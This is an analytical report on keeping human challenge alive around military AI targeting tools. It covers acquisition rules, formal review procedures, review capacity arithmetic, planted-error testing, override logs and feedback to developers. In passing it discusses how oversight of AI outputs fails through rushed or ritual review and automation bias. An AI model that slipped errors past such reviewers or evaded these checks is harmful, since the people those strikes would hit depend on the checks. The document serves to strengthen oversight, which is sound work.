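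The 18th Airborne Corps' experience suggests that the concern is realistic. Its main integrator, ECS Federal, could quickly bring in software companies or drop them. This gave companies a reason to respond to soldiers, but also a reason not to volunteer bad news about their own models. Some told Probasco that government staff treated them as "just contractors". But several companies worked at a loss because they believed in the project or found it technically interesting, so fear of losing a contract was not their only motive.

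The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that objecting openly can seriously harm a supplier. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The dispute was about how the military may use a model,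 so it does not show that the Pentagon would punish a company for reporting a fault. However, the appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for feedback, because a supplier that cannot change its model cannot correct the errors that users report.

### What the acquisition rules require

The Pentagon's main route for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, already calls for frequent releases and continual contact with users, so in principle it avoids the fault that Ding criticises. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well the pathway suits AI. They invented a targeting tool and an ordinary flight-planning program, worked through the required planning documents for both, and rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting tool, the guidance was explicit on testing but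 only partial on data, cybersecurity, later maintenance and human oversight.

Pentagon policy on responsible AI requires that someone be accountable for a system and that people be able to override it or switch it off. But the pathway requires neither an oversight plan nor a review of human oversight before development begins. An office can still choose to do both, but a less careful one could deliver a targeting tool without writing down when operators should not rely on it.

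Two other gaps affect feedback more directly. The rules do not clearly require a record that links each release to the data, model and settings behind it. If an analyst reports that the tool marked a barn as a bunker, developers may be unable to reconstruct the version she was using. The rules also set no standard for how far accuracy may fall before someone must retrain the model, so even a well-documented report might not lead to action. A White House budget office memo partly fills these gaps by supporting contract terms for monitoring a model after purchase and returning to an earlier version.

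One person with acquisition experience made all the ratings, and the targeting tool was hypothetical. The study is therefore better evidence of gaps in the rules than of what real programmes neglect.

### When an update moves the errors

Correcting a model quickly can create new problems. Lugo and Davis warn that an office may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks that the change needs. Programmers can often see which functions a change to conventional software affects, but reading the code won't show whether retraining a model on snowy images has also altered how it treats images taken at dusk. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that a neural network's behaviour depends on billions of values set in training, and that a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output. This is only indirect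 evidence about updates, but it explains why developers have to test a new version to learn where it fails.

Suppose an old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, all on images of snow. Analysts know this, check the snowy images and catch 45, so 5 get through. A new version makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, but they are on images taken at dusk, where analysts have learned to trust the tool. They catch 2, and 18 get through. Although the new version makes fewer errors, more than three times as many reach the next stage until the analysts learn its weaknesses.

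In experiments outside the armed forces, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that a more accurate update could make people and an AI system perform worse together if the new version made mistakes where users had come to rely on it. No study appears to have followed military users through a series of updates, so the size of the effect in a targeting cell is unknown.

Delaying a correction until everyone has retrained can also be dangerous, as Dhahran showed. Developers can reduce the problem by running the old and new versions on the same images and identifying the cases that only the new one gets wrong. They could then tell analysts, for example, that the update is better in snow but worse at dusk. The Patriot project office left this kind of detail out of its warning.

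## What can formal challenge procedures do, and where do they stop working?

An analyst who learns that an updated tool performs worse at dusk can act on that only if she has the authority to delay a nomination made at dusk. Formal challenge procedures are meant to give someone that authority. Armed forces have many such procedures, but most were written for weapons or war plans, and several let the person whose decision is being challenged make the final ruling.

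### What each procedure allows, and whom it binds

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have controls they can easily understand, information about the system's status, and clear steps for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires new approval.

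The directive binds the whole department, but it probably does not cover a tool like the Maven Smart System, because it applies only to weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon can include software that identifies possible targets and points them out to an operator, so a tool that feeds a weapon directly might count. Even then, the senior review would not cover it, because that review applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets themselves. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

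It is hard to tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review in the seven years since it began. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Reviews may have taken place in secret, or the prospect of review may have discouraged developers from proposing weapons that would require it.

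The rule may soon change. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to take account of AI's progress. The same month, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the human-judgement requirement into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft also contains provisions a challenger could use, including a means of stopping a system, records of the data and logic behind its target selections, and a central store of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office would check these systems, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress can still change or drop these provisions.

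"Legal review" can mean checking whether a weapon is lawful or advising on a particular strike. When the Pentagon buys or modifies a weapon, its lawyers must check that it complies with domestic and international law. Britain has a treaty duty to examine new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The United States and Israel have not joined that treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether the treaty covers software that only gives advice. Even a thorough weapons review takes place long before anyone knows which building the tool will propose as a target. Legal advice on a particular strike comes at the right moment, but a commander can reject it. She still has to obey the law.

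Target vetting by the American intelligence agencies is weaker still. Under the 2018 doctrine, the commander chooses whether to ask for it and can strike regardless of the answer. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 without releasing the new text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes new material on reducing civilian harm and a chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI did initiate actions, an unsure reviewer who did nothing would let them proceed, as happened with Patriot in its automatic mode.

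A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan and its assumptions, and a devil's advocate is one person with the same job. A British defence handbook published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) offers quick techniques that anyone can apply and more formal ones for complex problems when there is more time. In one formal technique, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", an analyst lists every plausible explanation and looks for evidence against each. Suppose a tool marks long tubes in a field as a rocket launcher. The tubes could just as well be irrigation pipes, so they can't show which explanation is right, however high the tool's confidence score. A pump at the end of the tubes would count against a launcher, and heavy vehicle tracks would count against pipes.

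The technique is sensible in theory, but a 2019 study by Mandeep Dhami and colleagues found only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The researchers randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not, and found that it may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent.

Britain's guidance on "reasonable challenge" became part of its response to the Iraq Inquiry. Sir John Chilcot, who led the inquiry, concluded in 2016 that ministers had based their Iraq policy on flawed intelligence that nobody had challenged. Civil Service World's *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants* quotes him as saying that "a duty to challenge" is missing from "sofa government", in which leaders settle things informally with a few advisers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The good operation*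 (2018) combines a checklist drawn from his report with the ministry's guide to reasonable challenge. The handbook prompts planners to ask about an operation's aims, options, legal basis and resources. It is guidance for policy officials, and it suits decisions that take weeks better than urgent target nominations.

Britain also has rules that cover AI decision-support tools directly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images or develops courses of action. The rules use "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice.

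Under the ministry's rules, staff *must* state clearly when they have used AI to produce a document or image. If the American analyst who wrote the false report about a Chinese ship had followed such a rule, readers of the report would have had a warning. But when a tool advises an operator, the responsible team *should* identify other sources of information, but does not have to. A challenger needs those sources much more than the label, because without them she can suspect an error but not confirm it. The ministry also calls the rules an "ideal end state" and allows teams that cannot yet comply to assess the risk and plan how to comply.

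Every major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence now has a senior officer responsible for compliance with its AI principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

| Procedure | What it lets someone do | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials can refuse an autonomous weapon | Yes, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems |
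| Legal review of a new weapon | Lawyers can find it unlawful | Yes, though its application to advisory software is disputed |
| Legal advice on a strike | A lawyer can object | The commander can reject the advice but not the law |
| Target vetting | Intelligence agencies can dispute a target's description | No |
| Red team or devil's advocate | A critic can attack the plan | Usually not |
| Reasonable challenge | Officials can question assumptions | No |
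| JSP 936 | Staff can insist on labels, legal advice and a named responsible person | The "must" rules do, with room for delay |

### The case for writing it down

Even a weak procedure changes what an objection means. Without one, a sergeant who questions a colonel's choice of target is criticising the colonel. If a rule requires her to record any doubt about a target's identity, she is doing her job, and the colonel would have to explain himself if he punished her for it. The rule cannot remove her fear of speaking up, but she can cite it in her defence.

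A procedure also leaves a record. If the analyst who wrote the 2019 note about Minab had attached a formal objection to the target's file, the objection would have stayed there even if the analyst changed posts, and each later reviewer would have had to address it. Investigators could have seen who read it and what they decided.

Perhaps the greatest benefit of a formal procedure is that it can stop the process until someone approves the next step. When a strike needs a signature, a reviewer who is unsure can delay it by not signing. In an informal system, she has to interrupt people who are already acting, which takes more confidence and better evidence.

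The British government has a procedure that offers all of this without giving the objector a veto. If the most senior civil servant in a department thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value, he can ask for a written "ministerial direction". The minister can still go ahead, but takes responsibility for the decision. The Better Government Initiative, a think tank of former top officials, saw a strong case for extending the system to breaches of the rules of cabinet government. A targeting cell could adopt a similar procedure, in which an analyst would record her doubt and a commander who wanted to proceed would sign a short reason for overruling her.

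The effect depends on who has to sign. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals of weapons that shoot down drones. Anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance in November, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.)

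It is reasonable to make officials justify a refusal that leaves troops without protection from drones. The memo does not concern AI targeting tools, but if a targeting cell required written reasons for rejecting a nomination and none for approving one, a tired reviewer with a slight doubt would find it easier to approve.

### How far 240 hours of review will go

The most obvious limit on formal challenge procedures is time. Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 targets a day and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. A proper check takes an hour and reveals 70 per cent of errors. If the headquarters has 24 reviewers who each work ten hours a day, they can check only 240 of the 1,000 targets.

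If the reviewers choose 240 nominations at random, they will examine 24 per cent of the errors, or 12 on average. They will recognise about 8 of those, and the other 42 or so errors will get through. The headquarters could truthfully report that it has a review procedure staffed by competent people, even though the procedure misses about five errors in six.

The number of errors caught is E × s × d, where E is the total number of errors, s is the share of those errors that fall in the nominations reviewers check, and d is the chance that a check reveals an error. Better reviewers raise d, but sending reviewers to the riskiest cases raises s, which can make more difference. For example, if the riskiest 240 nominations contain 60 per cent of the errors, the same reviewers will catch 21 errors in the same hours.

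| How reviewers use the 240 hours | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check 240 at random | 8 | 42 |
| Check the riskiest 240, which contain 60% of errors | 21 | 29 |
| Check the riskiest 240, which contain every error | 35 | 15 |
| Look at all 1,000 for 14 minutes each, with 10% detection | 5 | 45 |
| Accept only 240 nominations a day and check them all | 8 | 4 |

The third row shows the best result any ranking could achieve. The remaining 15 errors get through because an hour's check does not reveal them, so hiring enough reviewers to check all 1,000 nominations would not catch them either.

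Quick looks at everything do badly in the table because they are assumed to reveal only 10 per cent of errors. If a 14-minute look revealed more than 17 per cent, quick looks would beat full checks of a random sample. That detection rate is plausible for crude mistakes, such as coordinates in the sea, but much less plausible for mistakes such as a school with an outdated military label, unless the reviewer opens a recent image.

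Ranking by risk works only if somebody knows where the risk lies. The tool's confidence score can mislead, because it can be high even when the tool relies on an outdated record. If reviewers concentrated on low-scoring nominations and these contained only 10 per cent of the errors, they would catch 3 or 4 errors a day, fewer than if they chose nominations at random. The age of the latest image, the distance to the nearest homes and the number of independent sources would probably be better guides.

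The calculation leaves out correct nominations that reviewers reject by mistake. It also assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated, but one bad update might produce 50 similar mistakes that a reviewer could quickly learn to recognise.

Some decisions allow far less time than this. The operator of an air-defence system often has only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire (Bode, 2025, *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*). Bode thinks that armed forces have gradually come to accept this reduced control as adequate, without anyone deciding that it should be.

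### What reviewers can see and what they can stop

More time helps only if the reviewer has something new to look at. If a lawyer, an imagery specialist and a commander would each independently catch half of all errors, only one error in eight would get past all three. But if they all work from the same target folder, a mistaken label in it may get past all of them. Two reviewers with different sources can therefore catch more errors than five who share a folder.

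*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains how this weakness can go unnoticed. People often dismiss a decision-support tool's errors because they presume human oversight will correct them. The developer may then accept a fault, expecting the analyst to catch it, and the analyst may accept the output, expecting a lawyer to check it.

A reviewer who finds an error may still lack the authority to stop the strike. Vetters, red teams and lawyers mostly give advice. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate department after the surprise attack of 1973, when its analysts had been sure that Egypt would not go to war. The department could question assumptions but could not make commanders move troops. It still existed when Hamas launched another surprise attack in October 2023.

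Giving every reviewer a veto could block many good nominations. Suppose five people review each nomination and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 23 per cent of good nominations (1 − 0.95⁵). A temporary hold is a better compromise for planned targets, though it would take too long when a missile is due to arrive in a minute. Any reviewer could pause a nomination until someone found a second source or a named senior officer overruled the reviewer in writing.

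### Who gets the blame?

When a procedure requires someone to approve a decision, it also creates a person to blame if the decision goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, but here the nearest human absorbs the responsibility, which protects the technology and the organisation. The Patriot officer in the F/A-18 case came close to this role, because the Army's board recommended a reprimand for him even though it also criticised his training.

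The law needs someone to be answerable for an attack, and software cannot stand trial. If nobody had to approve a strike, everyone involved could blame the machine. But it is unfair for an organisation to make a person responsible without giving her the time, information or authority to exercise that responsibility. It is also dangerous, because an approver who expects to be blamed whatever she does may concentrate on showing that she followed procedure.

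Bode traces part of the problem to vagueness about the human's role. She lists several possible purposes, including keeping someone accountable, correcting errors, providing an emergency stop, slowing decisions down and respecting human dignity. These purposes make different demands on the person. Investigators can identify an officer who signs 200 approvals an hour, but with 18 seconds for each, he will correct very few errors. A commander who says only that there is "a human in the loop" may mean that someone is accountable, while the public thinks someone is correcting errors.

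### When objecting becomes a ritual

Reviewers can follow a procedure without challenging anything. The reported 20-second checks of names from Israel's Lavender system met a requirement for human approval. A red team's review can also become a formality if the planners invite the team late and leave the plan unchanged. After a few such sessions, its members may learn to raise small points that the planners can fix quickly.

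Assigned dissent may also work less well than sincere dissent. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated other group members' thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate did. A likely reason is that listeners can dismiss a role-player's argument as part of the role. The experiments used small groups of civilians in a laboratory, but the result suggests that a unit should look for an analyst who already has doubts before assigning someone to disagree.

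A good reviewer will approve nearly every nomination if nearly all of them are correct, so a low rate of objection does not by itself prove that a review has become a formality.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms at the University of Michigan, extends doubts like these to oversight rules in general. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that tell officials to supervise algorithms or keep the final decision. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. He also argues that the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty tools, on the assumption that a human will catch the faults.

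The second part of his argument is more troubling for armed forces. Suppose that without reviewers the commander would have trusted the tool with only 200 nominations a day, of which 10 would be wrong. Because he has reviewers, he accepts all 1,000. They catch 8 errors, as in the example above, and about 42 wrong nominations get through. The reviewers have made the average nomination slightly more accurate, but their presence has led to about four times as many wrong targets.

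A commander could reply that he also gets nearly five times as many correct targets, and that in a desperate defence this may be worth the extra wrong ones. Green's argument does not rule that out, but it does mean that the commander should justify the extra wrong targets openly, rather than rely on the existence of a review to justify them.

The first part of the argument is less certain in a military setting. Green drew on civilian evidence, such as studies of judges who receive computer-generated risk scores. The West Point cadets rejected more than nine in ten pieces of wrong AI advice when they could check the aircraft themselves, so people can evidently oversee some tools on some tasks. But the cadets had a clear picture, a simple question and no superior who wanted a particular answer.

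Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. A democratic body would then decide whether to approve it. Secrecy makes public approval difficult for a targeting tool, although a parliamentary committee could examine classified results. The demand for evidence is easier to meet, since a headquarters that promises human review could run an exercise at wartime pace and measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

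### Building challenge into the software

Supporters of "contestable AI" think better design can overcome some of these limits. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) surveys research on contestable AI, most of which concerns civilian decisions such as who gets a loan or a job. It describes a model by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues in which the affected person learns of the decision and the right to contest it, receives an explanation, and can start a review. An institution must also decide what can be contested, who can contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review follows.

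The model depends on the people affected by a decision being able to challenge it, which they cannot do in war. A person refused a loan knows her own income and has every reason to complain, but a family whose house is on a target list gets no notice or chance to appeal until it is too late. An analyst or lawyer has to object on the family's behalf, but knows much less about the house than the family does and has much less to lose by staying silent.

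Parts of the model still apply. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban distinguish a contestation rule, which sets out details such as deadlines in advance, from a contestation standard, which leaves them for someone to work out later. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" resembles a standard. It can apply to many weapons, but an operator who thinks she has too little time cannot easily prove that her commander has broken it. A rule requiring every reviewer to have access to an image from the past 30 days would be cruder, but she could tell at once whether the unit was complying.

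In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose military software that would let authorised staff reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work, and see which model, version, data and rules had shaped it. The software would send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a more senior reviewer, and no output could trigger an attack by itself. It would also log human interventions along with the model's version, so investigators could reconstruct how a mistake happened.

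These features could make it easier to object. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a ten-minute form, the software favours approval whatever the written policy is. Automatic referral also spares a junior analyst from deciding whether her doubt is worth a colonel's time. However, Wei and Shu outline a proprietary design and report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that its users would catch more errors. The software also doesn't add reviewers, so if it refers 500 cases a day to people who can examine 240, they will have the same problem as the headquarters with too many nominations.

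Hirsbrunner and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to system features and more to people's reasons for contesting and their organisations' culture. They include the option of rejecting an AI system altogether, which no feature of the system can provide.

### Setting limits before anyone reviews a case

In the last row of the review table, the headquarters limits its use of the tool instead of trying to catch the tool's errors afterwards. It accepts only as many nominations as its staff can properly check, and about 4 wrong ones get through, compared with 42. However, 760 nominations go unused each day, and about 722 of them are correct. A force with time to choose its targets may accept that loss, but a force under heavy attack probably would not.

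Other limits have smaller drawbacks. Commanders could forbid a tool's use in cities or in weather where it has failed tests. They could require a recent image of every fixed target, or two independent sources. The software could then block any nomination that breaks the rule. It would apply the limit as strictly to the thousandth target as to the first, without relying on an officer brave enough to object. Commanders would also decide in advance, when they have time to think about the harm they are willing to risk.

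Good limits use facts that the software can check even when the tool has misidentified the target. A ban on striking schools would not have protected the school at Minab, because the database listed it as a military building. A ban on striking any fixed site without a recent image could have protected it, because that rule would not have depended on the label.

American forces have used a numerical limit before, called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this number, the commander needed a superior's approval. The limit was meant to refer difficult decisions to superiors, not to define how many deaths were lawful. Dorsey uses it as an example of how people can rely on numbers instead of judgement. If the limit is ten and the estimate is nine, an officer may feel that someone has already approved the strike, although the law still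 requires him to weigh those nine deaths against the military gain and to look for ways to avoid them. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

That danger is greatest when a limit replaces a moral judgement with a number. It is much smaller for a limit on the age of an image, because nobody would think that a recent photograph makes an attack lawful. Such limits can remove nominations that no one should have to consider and leave reviewers more time for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the gain from a strike justifies the expected deaths.

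Limits should also be hard to waive for the people they restrain. A limit that a hurried commander can waive does little more than the database alerts that commanders reportedly disregarded before the Minab strike. Directive 3000.09 offers one model, since only the deputy secretary can waive its senior review. The deputy secretary could not rule on every strike that relies on an old photograph during a war, but a headquarters could reserve waivers for an officer who is not judged by the number of targets struck.

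## Which practices keep challenge going once a tool is routine?

Limits built into software stay in place, but the people who review its output get used to the tool, lose practice at working without it and move to other posts.

### Why challenge fades

People check a tool less once it has been right for a long time. Even those who keep checking tend to miss things that rarely appear. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe this "target prevalence effect" among airport screeners, who seldom see a real bomb. Making a tool more accurate can therefore make its remaining errors harder to spot.

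Skill also fades, because an analyst who only judges the boxes a tool has drawn gets little practice at finding a gun that the tool missed. Slides published by the National Academies summarise a 2013 meta-analysis of automation studies, which found that as machines took over more of a task, people monitored the task less and failed to notice when the machine went wrong.

Staff turnover removes the people who remember the tool's early faults. If half of a unit's analysts leave each year, regardless of experience, only one in eight of the original group is left after three years. Newcomers learn to use the tool from colleagues who already trust it. If those colleagues once reported a fault and never got an answer, newcomers may also learn that reporting is pointless.

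Several practices might slow this decline, but no published test appears to have followed a military unit using an AI decision-support tool.

| Practice | Who runs it | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| After-action review | Team leader or outside facilitator | Tested in armed forces, medicine and other fields for general performance, and with video-game players for finding an AI's faults |
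| Drill without the tool | Unit trainers | Researchers have tested airline pilots' unaided skills, but not whether drills preserve analysts' skills |
| Drill with a faulty tool | Unit trainers | Tested on engineering students |
| Planted errors | A small group outside the reviewing team | Tested in airport security |
| Override log | Analysts and software record; a specialist reads | Proposal for AI tools |
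| Answer to every report | A named officer or engineer | Proposal |
| Repeated assessment | Testers, lawyers and commanders | Proposal, with parallels in commercial software |

### After-action reviews

In an after-action review, the people involved in an event discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. The US Army has used such reviews for decades. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average effect on performance of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person or team with a review did better than about three quarters of those without one.

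The meta-analysis included a session only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information and met to learn, not to judge anyone. A meeting at which a colonel tells analysts what they did wrong would not qualify. The Australian Catholic University rates the quality of the meta-analysis as only modest because the studies in it varied in quality and their results differed widely.

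The studies also measured general performance, such as simulator scores, not willingness to challenge a tool. A targeting cell could use its reviews to learn to approve nominations faster.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested something closer to challenge. They adapted the Army's method and asked 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI to find faults in an AI player. Everyone saw the same explanation of the AI's reasoning. The 33 people in the review group also had to write down what the AI did, why they thought it did so and what they would change. The review group found 23 per cent of the ten known faults, against 8 per cent in the other group.

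The review group also made about twice as many mistaken reports. Its members submitted about 13 reports each, of which 18 per cent were right, while the others submitted about 6 each, of which 12 per cent were right. An engineer would have had to check roughly 11 false reports from each reviewer to find 2 real faults. The method helped, but its users still missed more than three quarters of the faults.

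When a team reviews its use of an AI tool, it should include outputs that it accepted without any sign of trouble. In 2005 Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi reported that soldiers on navigation exercises improved more when they reviewed their successes as well as their failures. With a targeting tool, apparent successes also need review because some are errors that nobody has noticed.

The team cannot find such errors without information about what the target really was. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, cites research showing that American post-strike assessments often rely on incomplete data and focus mostly on whether the attack achieved its military aim. Reviewers who rely on such an assessment could praise the analysts for a strike on the wrong house. Collecting better evidence takes drones and intelligence staff away from other work,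 which is likely to be a greater burden than the meeting itself.

### Practising without the tool, or with a bad one

In a drill without the tool, trainers give analysts raw images and ask them to find and identify objects. The best available evidence on which skills need this practice comes from aviation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, but many had trouble with mental work that the automation normally did, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

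An analyst may similarly remember how to operate the image viewer but be slower to decide what matters in an unmarked image. The drill tests the tool as well as the staff, because it can reveal omission errors, which do not appear in override logs. For example, three analysts working unaided may all find a launcher that the tool left unmarked. An hour a week would take 2 per cent of a 50-hour week, and commanders will be most reluctant to spare it during a war, when the tool is used most.

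Drilling with a faulty tool teaches people what its failures look like. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and then suggested a diagnosis. They warned all the students that the aid might fail, and half of the students also experienced two missed alarms during training.

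In the test that followed, 80 per cent of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice the aid's first missed alarm in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed alarms. The two groups did about equally well at the next missed alarm, probably because the warned group had learned from the first.

However, the practice did not help participants catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 per cent of participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. One in five of those who accepted it had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch for missed alarms.

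Trainers should therefore include both false targets and missed ones. The study had only about ten people in each group. It tested them on the same day as the training, so it does not show how often a unit would need to repeat the drill. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), however, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment does not refute this, since some trained students still missed the alarm and most accepted the wrong diagnosis, but a drill can be worth the time if it prevents some errors.

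### Planting errors among the real outputs

Airports test their screeners continuously. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the object was one of these images. This gives screeners practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

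Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projected-image tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past security. Screeners who found more projected images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners scored higher on the projected images than on the real items, perhaps because some projections look artificial. Projected-image scores are therefore likely to overstate how often screeners find real threats.

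A targeting headquarters could give the job to a small group outside the reviewing team. The group would take old nominations whose true identity is known, alter some of them and slip them into a training stream. It should keep them out of the live stream, where a reviewer who missed a fictitious target could send it on towards an artillery battery. A screener who misses a projected gun endangers nobody, because there is no gun in the bag. The drawback of using a training stream is that reviewers who know they are training may look harder than they do at work.

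The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends largely on which errors are planted. In a study of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors overall, 29 per cent of the smallest and 55 per cent of the largest. Organisers who plant only obvious errors can therefore report a high detection rate without learning whether reviewers would notice an out-of-date label on a school.

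### What does it mean to find 14 out of 20?

Suppose the group plants 20 errors in a month and the reviewers find 14. Their detection rate is 70 per cent, but with so few tests, luck strongly affects the result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the reviewers could be missing anywhere from one in seven such errors to about half.

The next month they find 17, or 85 per cent. The interval for this second result is 64 to 95 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the first, so the increase is not good evidence that a new training course helped. If the group had planted 200 errors and the reviewers had found 140, the rate would again be 70 per cent, but the interval would be much narrower, at 63 to 76 per cent. Even that range applies only to errors like the planted ones.

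Twenty errors are also too few for ranking individuals. At the airport, each screener needed roughly 100 tests before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences in performance rather than chance. The researchers' formula implies that with 20 tests the share would be only about a third. They recommend at least 80 per cent before the results affect someone's job, which required between 159 and 324 tests per screener in six months. A headquarters that plants 20 errors a month can learn something about a team, but it should not use the results to decide whom to promote.

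### What an override log can reveal

An override log records what the tool recommended, what the user decided and ideally why. Kwik suggests that the software should record every input and output, as a flight recorder does. This would spare analysts most of the writing, and investigators could see what the tool produced even when nobody objected. Someone still has to read the log, perhaps an integrator who checks each week for rejections that cluster around one kind of weather, place or software version. There is no evidence yet that this makes reviewers more vigilant.

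The override rate in the log depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as on how vigilant its users are, so commanders who treat it as a measure of vigilance may be misled. The rate is e × d + (1 − e) × f, where e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of wrong outputs that users reject, and f is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Two units can have the same override rate even if one unit's tool makes ten times as many errors.

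| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 14 | 50 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 36 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 | 150 |

Unit B makes no needless overrides but lets through 25 times as many errors as the other unit. A commander who saw only their override rates could not tell the units apart.

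Planted errors help because they let a unit estimate the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch. If an independent checker confirms that 28 of a unit's 50 overrides were right, and reviewers catch 70 per cent of real errors, the tool made about 40 errors (28 ÷ 0.7) and 12 got through. If the detection rate could be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent, between 5 and 30 errors could have got through. The number could be higher if real errors are harder to find than planted ones, as they were at the airport. Checking a random sample of accepted outputs would give the unit a second estimate that does not depend on the planted errors.

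### Answering everyone who reports

A person who reports a fault needs to know that someone has read the report and what will happen next. A named officer or engineer could acknowledge each report within a day or two, then send one of a few answers. For example, the reply could say that the fault is fixed, that users should avoid the tool in certain conditions, or that the developers disagree and why. If the developers give their reasons for disagreeing, the person who reported the fault can challenge them.

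Promising replies to people who report faults is a proposed practice, supported mainly by the reasons people give for staying quiet. British service personnel who did not complain about mistreatment often said they doubted anything would be done. A large headquarters could easily test the practice by promising replies to half its teams and comparing how many confirmed faults each half reported.

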